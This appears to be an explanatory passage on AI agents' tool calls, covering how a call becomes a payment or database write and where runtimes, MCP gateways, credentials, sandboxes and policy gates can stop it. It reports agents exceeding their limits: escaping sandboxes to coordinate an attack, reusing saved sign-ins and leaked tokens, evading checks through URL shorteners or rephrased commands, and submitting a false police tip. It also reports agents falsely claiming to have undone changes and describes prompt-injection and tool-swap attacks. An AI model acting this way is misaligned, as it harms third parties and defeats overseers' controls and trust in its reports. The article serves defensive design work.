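# AI agents' tool calls and their outside effects: where funds transfers, database writes and credit decisions can be stopped

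## How a model's output becomes an effect in the world

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task and a record of what has happened so far, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, pay invoices, maintain software and sort loan applications. Unlike a chatbot's text, which is only displayed to the user, some of an agent's text triggers other software that moves money, deletes a record or sends an applicant a refusal.

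In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) likewise treat a language model as "agentic" once it can call APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of requests that programs accept from one another). Where someone can still stop a mistake between the model's text and a payment depends on which pieces of software handle the text, and in what order.

### One call, step by step

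An agent might pay bills for a small company. Its developer has written a function, `transfer(to, amount)`, for the model to use to send money from the company's bank account. Developers call such a function a tool. The runtime is the program around the model that receives its output and runs the tools.

The runtime first sends the model a description of the tool in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values:

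```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Pay a supplier from the operating account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
      "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 1000000,
                  "description": "Amount in cents" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
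  }
}
```

The block under `parameters` is the schema, which specifies the arguments a call must have and the form each may take. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, such definitions go into the system message (the standing instructions that precede the user's request) in a syntax that the model learned in training. The model receives this description but not the code that implements the function.

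Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's invoices, and one of them is a paper supplier's bill for $480. The model emits something like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "name": "transfer",
  "arguments": "{\"to\": \"20417733\", \"amount\": 48000}"
}
```

This is a tool call. It is still only text, and no money has moved. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." If the runtime discarded the text now, nothing outside the conversation would change.

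The runtime normally parses the text into a data structure that a program can read and compares it with the schema. Then it looks up the function name. OpenAI's sample code does this with a short list of cases, one per function, and raises an error for any name not on the list. When it finds `transfer`, the runtime calls the developer's function with the two arguments. One response can contain several calls, so the runtime must be able to process them all.

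The function then attaches a credential, such as a secret key, to show the bank that the request comes from the company. The operator stored this credential beforehand, and the model doesn't need to see it. The bank's system checks the key and the balance, debits one account, credits another, and returns a confirmation number or an error. The runtime copies that result into the conversation under the same `call_id` and sends the conversation back to the model, which either makes another call or writes its closing message.

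An agent's final message is poor evidence that anything happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 recorded runs of 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of runs reported a tool's result although no tool had run. This happened mainly because the test's runtime accepted the final answer and dropped the tool call when a model wrote both in the same output. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and a stricter runtime would prevent most such cases. Still, the runtime's parsing rule determined whether the same model output would book an appointment or do nothing.

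The bank at the end of the path also runs software with its own rules. Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who asks an agent for any book on an obscure theory and sets no price limit. The agent finds a copy at $24 million, a price driven up by two sellers' competing pricing programs, and places the order. The shop's system passes the charge to the card company's system, which declines it because it exceeds the historian's credit limit. The refusal passes back through the shop to the agent, which reports that it could not buy the book. Desai and Riedl conclude that online commerce already has much of the machinery needed to contain agents. Their example makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because a card company checks whether the customer can pay and whether the charge looks like fraud, but not whether the customer wanted that book. The wrong book at $300 would probably have gone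 through, leaving the historian to dispute the charge afterwards.

Software always stands between a model's output and an effect, but the company that deployed the agent does not always run that software. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and sandboxed code on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished by the time the developer's program sees them.

### What schema validation establishes

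Model providers can now enforce a schema as the model writes by blocking any output that would violate it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a guarantee that every required field is present, each value has the right type, and any value restricted to a fixed list is on that list. Developers can also specify a range for a number or a pattern for a string. For the call above, these checks ensure that `to` is a string of eight digits and `amount` is a whole number of cents between 1 and 1,000,000, with no missing or extra fields.

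Validation does not check whether account 20417733 belongs to the paper supplier, whether the company owes the money, whether the agent already paid the bill yesterday, or whether the agent's user would permit the payment if asked. The amount is in cents, so if a model writes 480 for a $480 bill, the call is valid but is for $4.80. The $10,000 ceiling on each payment does enforce a small part of policy, but twenty payments of $9,000 each would pass.

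Schema enforcement can also cause errors. Because `to` is a required field, a model working from an invoice with no account number still has to write eight digits. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and may invent values when the input does not match it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values in that case.

Forcing a model to produce well-formed tool calls seems to do little to make those calls correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared open-weight models with and without enforcement. The Llama and Mistral models already produced well-formed calls every time, and enforcement changed the share of calls with the right function and arguments by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the well-formed share by 15.5 points but the correct share by only 5.5, about what one would expect if enforcement had fixed the format of some calls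 that were otherwise right.

Gurram measured the damage caused by wrong arguments that pass validation. After a model wrote its first call, but before the runtime executed it, the experiment replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester for London or one patient's identifier for another's. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with the same model and task, the share of wrong final outcomes rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the tampered ones. Among pairs where the altered call ran without any error, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. The baseline is high partly because the prompt did not show the models the schemas, so the increase is more informative about current agents than the absolute figures, which are a poor guide. The validation step could not catch the swapped value, and the models seldom recovered from it.

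### Narrow and general tools

Validation is most effective when the tool is narrow. In OpenAI's refund example, if the program already knows which order the customer is looking at, the developer should define `submit_refund()` with no arguments and let ordinary code supply the order number. The model can then call the function or not, but it cannot select the wrong order.

At the other extreme, the same guide shows a tool that accepts any string as input and is described only as executing arbitrary Python code. Anthropic publishes similarly open-ended tools for running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), controlling a browser and controlling a whole desktop. A raw HTTP tool, which sends any web request to any address, is just as open-ended. A schema for the shell tool can require the command to be a string, but the command that lists a folder and the command that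 wipes it both meet that requirement. With a browser, the call that pays a supplier may be just a click at a certain point on the screen.

An agent can also use a general tool to get around the limits on a narrow one. If the bill-paying agent has a shell on the machine that stores the bank key, it can send a request directly to the bank, and the $10,000 ceiling in the schema of `transfer` does not apply.

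Developers give agents general tools, such as a shell, because an agent can use them for jobs that nobody wrote a function for. Anthropic has also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these particular tools, so the model calls them more reliably than custom equivalents. But general tools make it harder to judge a call before it runs. A refund tool's name mostly indicates what the call will do. With a database tool that takes any query, a checker has to interpret the query text, and even a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can invoke a function that changes data.

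OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a newer pattern between these two, lets the model write a short JavaScript program that makes many calls, with loops and conditions. OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment without network access, so the program can reach outside systems only through tools the developer enabled. The developer's runtime still executes each call to the developer's own tools. OpenAI nonetheless advises developers to keep writes as direct calls by default, and to check arguments and permissions on every call, whether the model or a program made it.

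### The Model Context Protocol

In the example so far, the developer wrote `transfer` by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a runtime use tools hosted by somebody else. The bank, or a firm that sells invoicing software, operates an MCP server. The runtime sends a `tools/list` request and gets back names, descriptions and schemas, which it passes to the model as before. When the model emits a call, the runtime forwards it:

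```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "transfer",
    "arguments": { "to": "20417733", "amount": 48000 }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries metadata, such as the protocol version. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and its main change was to make the protocol stateless. A server must not rely on anything from earlier requests, so each request has to contain everything needed to process it (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026). The project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) put downloads of its main software libraries at close to half a billion a month. Downloads are a rough guide to use because they include automated installs, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise within the year and lists over 950 servers in Claude's directory.

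MCP adds a server to the path, which now contacts the bank and may also hold the bank key. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers calls, requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Whether a given server does so is up to its developers, since the message looks the same either way.

The Model Context Protocol specification also distinguishes two kinds of failure. A call to an unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error. An out-of-range value or a breach of a business rule produces an ordinary result with an error flag, and the specification recommends passing such results to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and try again. This is convenient for a weather lookup, but if a bank refuses a transfer because it is over the limit, the model may try again with a slightly smaller amount.

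### Effects, commit and what can be undone

An effect is a change outside the model and its conversation, such as money moved, a row deleted or a notice sent. Commit is the moment when an effect becomes durable or visible to others, after which the runtime cannot simply discard it. Stopping a mistake before commit takes almost no effort. The term "commit" comes from databases, where a program can group changes into a transaction and either commit them all or roll them all back.

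Agents' tools can commit changes sooner than a user might expect. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a database tool that runs a single write query per call. Each update committed before the tool returned its result, so a ROLLBACK command in a later call had no effect because no transaction was open. To keep a transaction open across several MCP calls, a server has to issue an identifier for it and accept that identifier on each later call, because the protocol does not link one call to the next.

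Once an effect has committed, what matters is how far anyone can take it back.

| Class of effect | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing, since nothing changed | Looking up a balance |
| Recoverable write | Putting back a saved earlier state, which the operator can do alone | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable effect | A further action that reaches an acceptable state, though not the same one | Blocking a card: unblocking it does not bring back the purchases that failed meanwhile |
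| Irreversible effect | Impossible, or possible only with someone else's consent | Sending an email; releasing a wire transfer |

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on who has to undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if there is an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Read literally, that makes a transfer reversible, since an equal payment in the other direction restores both balances, but only the recipient can make that payment. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as reversible only if the runtime, holding a recent snapshot, can restore the earlier state without outside coordination. Under this definition, deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime does not control is irreversible, even if the store's owner keeps backups. This is the better test for deciding what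 an agent may do unattended, because a company cannot rely on a recipient to send money back.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is responsible must already have the power to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition but fail the other two. A public post fails the third because people who read it before it was deleted may still remember it.

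Experiments suggest that a tool's name is a weak guide to its class. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text, but it also erased the later edits in all eight trials where someone else had changed the file in the meantime. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it did not recover an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor in any of the three.

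Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 MCP tools from 20 servers, adding a fifth class, "hard to recover", for effects whose reversal needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort. They labelled 333 tools (62.1%) as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. The irreversible tools make up 56.7% of the 203 that change anything, but that share is uncertain. Each tool's base label reflects its broadest effect, which raises the count. But when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, the 148 resulting ratings matched the original labels in only 75 cases and were more severe in 67.

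*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly grades twelve classes of action at a financial firm by how reversible they are. Drafting a memo or recommending a decision is fully reversible, and placing a hold is partly reversible. Releasing a wire transfer and filing a regulatory report are irreversible, and the filing also has legal effect. A single task can span most of this range. If an agent reads an applicant's file and recommends refusing the loan, the bank can discard the recommendation until a later tool call sends the refusal letter.

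## Where a call can be stopped

Before the bill-paying agent's transfer reaches the supplier's account, the call passes through software run by the model provider, the developer, perhaps the company's security staff or the operator of an MCP server, and finally the bank. Any of them can stop the payment, but each has different information when the call arrives.

| Point on the path | Who controls it | Information available there |
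|---|---|---|
| Training and instructions | The model provider trains; the developer and user instruct | The conversation so far |
| Runtime | The agent's developer | Each call with its arguments, plus any history the developer stores |
| Gateway | Usually the IT or security staff of the company using the agent | Each message on its way to a tool server |
| Credentials | Whoever administers the account | Who is asking, and for which powers |
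| Sandbox or network | Whoever runs the machine | Files, running programs and network addresses |
| Receiving service | The bank, shop or website owner | The request, the account and the service's own records |
| Recovery after commit | The owner of the affected data or money, often with a recipient's help | The actual outcome, once somebody notices it |

### Inside the agent's own software

A provider can train a model to ask before it acts, and a developer can write "never pay a new supplier without asking" into the system message. Both make a bad tool call less likely, but neither can stop one that the model has already written. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy conclude in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that prompting cannot enforce a rule, because nothing prevents the action if the model chooses it anyway.

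Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent will read. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline simulations and ran current models in them. In the twelve simulations that copied published injection exploits against commercial products, five current models did harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In adjusted versions of eight of these exploits, the older GPT-4.1-mini followed the planted instructions in five, and each current model followed them in between none and four.

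Instructions did much less against ordinary hazards that nobody had planted. In simulations where the models had already done harm repeatedly, they still did harm in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message restated the rule. A note naming the hazard and its consequence after each tool output worked better. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other four models in at most 62%, compared with 83% to 98% with a neutral note of the same length. But someone has to know about the hazard beforehand to write such a note.

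The runtime's main opportunity to stop a tool call comes at dispatch, when it looks up the function and runs it. At that point the developer's code has the function's name, all its arguments and, if the developer stores them, every earlier call and result. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that agent products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI already apply lists of permitted commands and ask the user for permission at this step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) for the company's own model tests. If the classifier flags an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

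Calls to tools on the provider's own servers bypass this step. A shell leaves a larger gap, because a program started by a command can send requests that never become tool calls. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a helper function to send email directly instead of using the email tool its company monitors. They want the check to run outside the agent, partly because an agent that can write code could in principle also get around checks running in its own process.

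A check inside one agent's runtime also covers only that agent. In another of their examples, a financial firm has an advisory agent and a trading agent and must keep information about pending deals from passing between the two sides of the business. If the advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to the trading agent, both stay within their permissions, but the advisory agent may end up with restricted data alongside related information from the trading side. Only someone with both agents' records could notice the breach.

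Users can also step in. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent products and describe controls for pausing an agent or taking over its task. They caution that a pause works only as well as the product handles actions already under way.

### Between the runtime and the tools

A gateway is a server that relays traffic between runtimes and tool servers. A company can use one to apply the same rules to all its agents, including those it bought from somebody else. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier by requiring requests sent over the web to carry the kind of request and the tool's name in HTTP headers, the labelled lines that precede the body of a web request:

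```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: transfer

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "transfer",
            "arguments": {"to": "20417733", "amount": 48000}}}
```

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release announcement, gateways can now use these headers to route, count and authorize requests without parsing the JSON. The headers are enough to enforce a rule that a certain agent may never call `transfer`. Enforcing a $500 limit on transfers requires reading the body, which contains the amount. The operator can have the gateway parse the body too, but neither the headers nor the body normally contains the user's original request. Because MCP is now stateless, a gateway must keep its own tally to add up a day's payments.

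An MCP tool can also change after the user approves it while keeping the same name. Wang and colleagues reproduced an attack of this kind. When approval was tied to the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When it was tied instead to a hash of the tool's description (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does), which the software compared at every call, harm followed in none of 16. But a hash of the description would not reveal changes in the server's code. In another simulation, a mail server added a hidden recipient to every message. A gateway in front of that server would have received a proper request. Local tools, shell commands and direct web requests need not pass through the gateway.

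Credentials impose a firmer limit. If the bank issues the agent a key that can prepare payments but not release them, the agent cannot release a payment with that key, whatever the model outputs. Kaptein and colleagues call this genuine enforcement, but point out that it usually ignores context. An agent with permission to read a customer database and to send email can leak the database, and its permissions are the same whether or not it does.

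Agents that get around a narrow credential usually do so by using a broader one within their reach. An OpenAI agent got into health portals run by the Australian government, among them one for Medicare statistics, and in September 2026 the government began to investigate. When Wang and colleagues recreated that incident, their five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

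A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses anything inside it can reach. Its limits also apply to programs that a shell command starts, which a dispatch check misses. But if the agent has to reach the bank's address to pay suppliers, the sandbox also lets wrong payments through.

Any service that agents can reach from inside a sandbox is a possible way out. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through cybersecurity tests in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. Wang and colleagues recount that agents with an impossible task tried to cheat through the company's internal package repository, noticed agents from other sandboxes there, and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

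Wang and colleagues replicated only the first step of this, in which the agents begin to communicate. When a configuration file listed a shared board, 11 of the 35 agents missing a key they needed posted on it. When the same line listed a read-only copy of the board, none of 70 agents did. A rule in the prompt against messaging other workers barely helped, since 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

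### At the receiving service and after commit

A payment order ends up at the bank whether it comes from a dedicated tool, a script or a browser, so the receiving service is the hardest point to avoid. The bank also holds records that the agent's side may lack, such as the account's limits and past payees. But like the historian's card company, it generally does not know what the user asked for, and an order sent with a valid key looks like the customer's own.

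In the new version of MCP, a server can respond to a tool call with a request for input, such as a confirmation. The client, which is the software on the agent's side, then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, which sells hosted databases, wants to use this to check with users before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. Because the answer comes back through the client, the server's operator depends on that software to have asked a person.

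After a call commits, the only option is recovery, and somebody must first notice the harm. The agent's final message is as poor a guide to harm as it is to success. In the simulations, it omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Searching the logs afterwards works better but can be slow. In its September 2026 assessment of tests that had unintended internet access, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing an incident from January, which it identified only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

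*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. Without warning the developer, Claude Code chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. The requests were presumably valid and the account had permission to make them, so the cloud provider had no obvious reason to refuse. A spending cap on the account would probably have limited the loss.

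### Histories that look the same to a check

Chen and colleagues explain in general terms why a check can fail even when its rules are right. They treat an agent's run as a history *H*, the sequence of everything it reads, decides and does. A check *M* receives only part of that history, written π_M(*H*). Suppose that *H* breaks a rule and another history *H*′ doesn't, but

π_M(*H*) = π_M(*H*′).

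Then *M* has the same input in both cases and cannot reliably decide which action to let through.

Their example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, which contain a secret API key, summarizes the failures and posts a note to the on-call team on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The note says that requests fail with a certain 32-character string, which could be a harmless request number or the key. A gate in front of Slack receives the same channel and text in both cases. Only the log line the string came from distinguishes them, and the gate doesn't receive that information.

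Guessing does not help either. If the gate blocks this message with probability *p*, it wrongly blocks the harmless note with probability *p* and misses the leak with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A more capable model in the gate's place would have the same total, because its input would be identical in both cases.

Exact matches like this are an extreme case. Real messages often contain some clue, and a scanner that recognizes the usual format of a company's keys will catch many leaks. Some violations are visible in a single call, such as a payment above a fixed limit. The argument applies to rules about how an action came about, such as a ban on emailing anything derived from the customer database. To enforce those rules, the check needs more of the history, or the decision has to wait until more of it exists.

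An action can be held back only before it commits, so Chen and colleagues propose holding outward-facing actions until the whole task can be checked. In their test, checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of 45 risky multi-step workflows before commit. They built the workflows to show violations spread over several steps, so the test confirms that the gap exists but doesn't measure how often it matters in ordinary use.

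### Rebuilding reported incidents

ROGUE-AI, the system that Wang and colleagues built for their simulations, provides better evidence of what goes wrong in practice than news reports do, because it tests the reported causes. Its language-model agents collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could open. Of these, 199 qualified because the sources supported the report, the AI agent involved had chosen the action that caused the harm, and a simulation could recreate the incident without training a model. The system then built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

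A replication consists of a task, an offline environment containing the hazard that the report blames, and a program that inspects the final state and decides whether harm occurred. All but two also have a matched control, meant to keep the task and remove only the hazard. If the hazard is a test suite that overwrites the live database, for instance, the control's tests write to a temporary one. For a model *M*, hazard *H* and harm *h*, the quantity of interest is

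τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)],

where "do" means that the experimenter put the hazard in place or took it away. In words, it is how much more often the model does harm when the hazard is there.

Five models each ran every condition three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 18% of sessions with the hazard, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. None exceeded 1% in the controls. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could run only 63 of the replications. It did harm in 12% of sessions on those, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

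Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications. That figure includes 23 replications in which only older or weaker models did the harm and 16 that worked only after revision. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. Some of the early incidents seem to be mistakes that current models no longer make.

Of the 199 qualifying incidents, 72 caused real harm, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. Only 2 were prompt injection. In 23 the agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount, and in 21 it took a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed or limited. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary, and 76 were prompt injection. Most of the incidents that caused real harm contained no planted instructions for a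 filter to find. Attackers still matter, most of all when users install their software. Replications with a malicious tool or package produced harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, the highest rates of any cause.

About half of the replications also ran with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some of these, Wang and colleagues wrote a variant in which the same harmful action takes a different form. Added up over the five models, the results were:

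| Defence | Harmful sessions, original incident | Harmful sessions, variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on the tool call, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking, which follows where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

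Checks on the tool call worked well until the agent took the same action in a different form. The weak checks matched text. One blocked web paths listed in a site's robots.txt file (pages that automated visitors should avoid), but GPT-5.6-luna fetched the same data from an unlisted path in all 3 sessions. Another scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed balances sent in an attached spreadsheet. Data-flow tracking worked better because it does not depend on what the data looks like when it leaves.

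The perfect score for confirmation is a best case, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, was never hurried or confused as a real person might be, and faced no attempts to trick it. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than with no defence (94 of 234), while the other four models finished a larger share. The defences ran on different sets of replications, so these completion figures and the rows of the table are only roughly comparable.

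All of this happened in simulations with a single simple agent program. As a check, Wang and colleagues ran ten destructive-action replications in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Each product did harm in 3 of 30 sessions. The harm always occurred in the same incident, in which the agent copies empty iCloud placeholders instead of the real files and then deletes the source. The placeholders pass the check the user asked for, so a gate that repeated that check would pass them too.

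### What incident catalogues can and cannot count

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where somebody showed the harm to be possible, even on a live product. News coverage tends to blur this distinction. The paper classifies the Replit coding agent's deletion of a live database in 2025 as realized harm. In EchoLeak, researchers used a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The paper classifies this as demonstrated capability because no source documents harm to a customer.

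The registry holds 487 records. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved realized harm. That share mostly reflects how many records of each kind people published, not how often agent failures do damage. In the full registry, only 2 of 199 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed to vendors had led to realized harm, compared with 87 of 92 failures without an adversary. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues say their counts cannot estimate failure rates, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

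The 92 failures without an adversary are consistent with the ROGUE-AI findings, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because both catalogues rely on public reports and include some of the same incidents. Both catalogues also provide little evidence about which control point works in practice. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any control performed, and people seldom report controls that worked.

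Al Hasan and Biswas studied failures that required no attacker. They collected 16,586 issues from the public bug trackers of 13 coding tools and models, used three language models to narrow these to 789, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They rated 326 of these (60%) high or critical on a five-point scale, where critical means immediate and irreversible harm, such as the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. Over 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Users rarely file a report when an agent behaves well or makes a trivial slip, so the 60% is weak evidence of how severe a typical failure is.

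Instructions alone do not reliably prevent an agent from making a forbidden change. In one complaint, a developer said they had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live system without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change. A runtime that blocked edits to existing files would have prevented the change, however the model interpreted the instruction.

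### Effects through the open web

Most of these controls are easiest to apply when the agent has a separate tool for each kind of effect. With general web access, an agent can cause an outside effect through any form on any site. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to evade limits in a tool that fetches web pages.

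The case that drew most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that on 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

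The receiving site limited the damage by marking the tip as spam and never forwarding it (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Associated Press). Anthropic was much slower to detect the submission, finding it on 28 September and telling the police on 7 October (AFP, 2026, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*). The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

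In another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission step, but the model submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. On an unfamiliar website, neither the model nor a gate that receives only "click here" can easily tell which click completes the action. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

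Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser. It used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally costs a fee, so requiring credentials did not stop the queries.

Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its fetch tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. Several models got around the limit by putting long addresses through free URL shorteners. This resembles the rephrased actions that got past text-matching checks in ROGUE-AI, except that no attacker was involved. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish the task as given. This can happen with any restriction that leaves another route open.

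Anthropic rates the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has switched off live internet access for all internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches actions like these. This blocks every web route, but it would also stop an agent from paying suppliers through a bank's website.

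## Rules checked before a call runs

A gate is more selective than switching off a whole route. It is a component outside the model that receives each tool call before it runs and decides what happens to that call. In effect it is a function:

decision = *g*(tool, arguments, state, policy)

A gate checks the tool and arguments in a call against its policy, a set of explicit rules, and its state, which is whatever it has recorded so far, such as earlier calls and running totals. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of such gates, allows three decisions: let the call through, block it, or replace it with another. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed open specification, adds two more: suspend the call until more information arrives, or ask for further authorization. If an agent adds an outside party to a customer email, a gate could send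 the email, block it, remove the extra address, or ask the user.

A gate can be a very small script. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows one that runs before a shell command and denies it if the text contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The script checks only the tool and its arguments. Like most text matching, it misses equivalents such as `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing but doesn't contain the forbidden string.

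Other rules need more than the call itself. These examples come from Kaptein and colleagues:

| Rule | What the gate needs |
|---|---|
| The agent may work only during permitted hours | Which agent it is, and the time |
| A personal-data check must come before any access to personal data | The proposed call and the earlier steps |
| A high-risk agent needs approval before any outside action | The agent, the call and the earlier steps |
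| An agent that has read one side's deal data may not touch the other side's | All of these, plus records shared across agents |

Kaptein and colleagues want every rule to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same decision. An auditor who has the inputs can rerun the rule and confirm why a payment went through. They also note that a gate rarely has to reread the whole history, because most rules need only a few stored values, such as whether an approval has occurred.

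### One rule, traced

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes two languages for writing such rules. Each rule in the older one, Cedar, starts with `permit` or `forbid` and names who is acting, the action and what it acts on. A rule can also include conditions introduced by `when` or `unless`, as *AutoCedar* (2026) explains. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a request goes through only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. Cedar rules cover only the current request, but rules in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026, can also refer to earlier events.

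AWS gives an example that limits transfers to accounts the agent has recently looked up. Simplified and adapted to the bill-paying agent, it would be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    Action::"find_supplier"::response{
      output.account: context.input.to
    }
};
```

One rule allows a transfer only if the `find_supplier` tool has returned the transfer's account number within the past hour. A second rule permits all supplier lookups. Suppose the agent reads a paper supplier's invoice and tries to pay account 20417733 without looking up the supplier. The gate has no lookup on record, so neither rule permits the transfer and the gate blocks it. The agent then looks up the supplier, `find_supplier` returns 20417733 from the company's supplier list, and the gate records the result. When the agent retries the transfer,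 the gate allows it. If a forged invoice later gives a different account number, the gate blocks that payment because the number doesn't match the one the lookup returned.

The rule works because the gate's record comes from the tool's result, not from the agent's description of it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, likewise accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's messages.

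The rule does not limit the amount or stop the agent from paying the same bill twice. It also depends on the supplier list, because an agent that can add suppliers can add the forged account, look it up and then pay it.

### A daily cap, and how to get around it

Suppose a company allows at most $1,000 a day to any recipient. The gate keeps one running total *s* for each combination of recipient *k* and day *w*. It allows a payment of *v* dollars if

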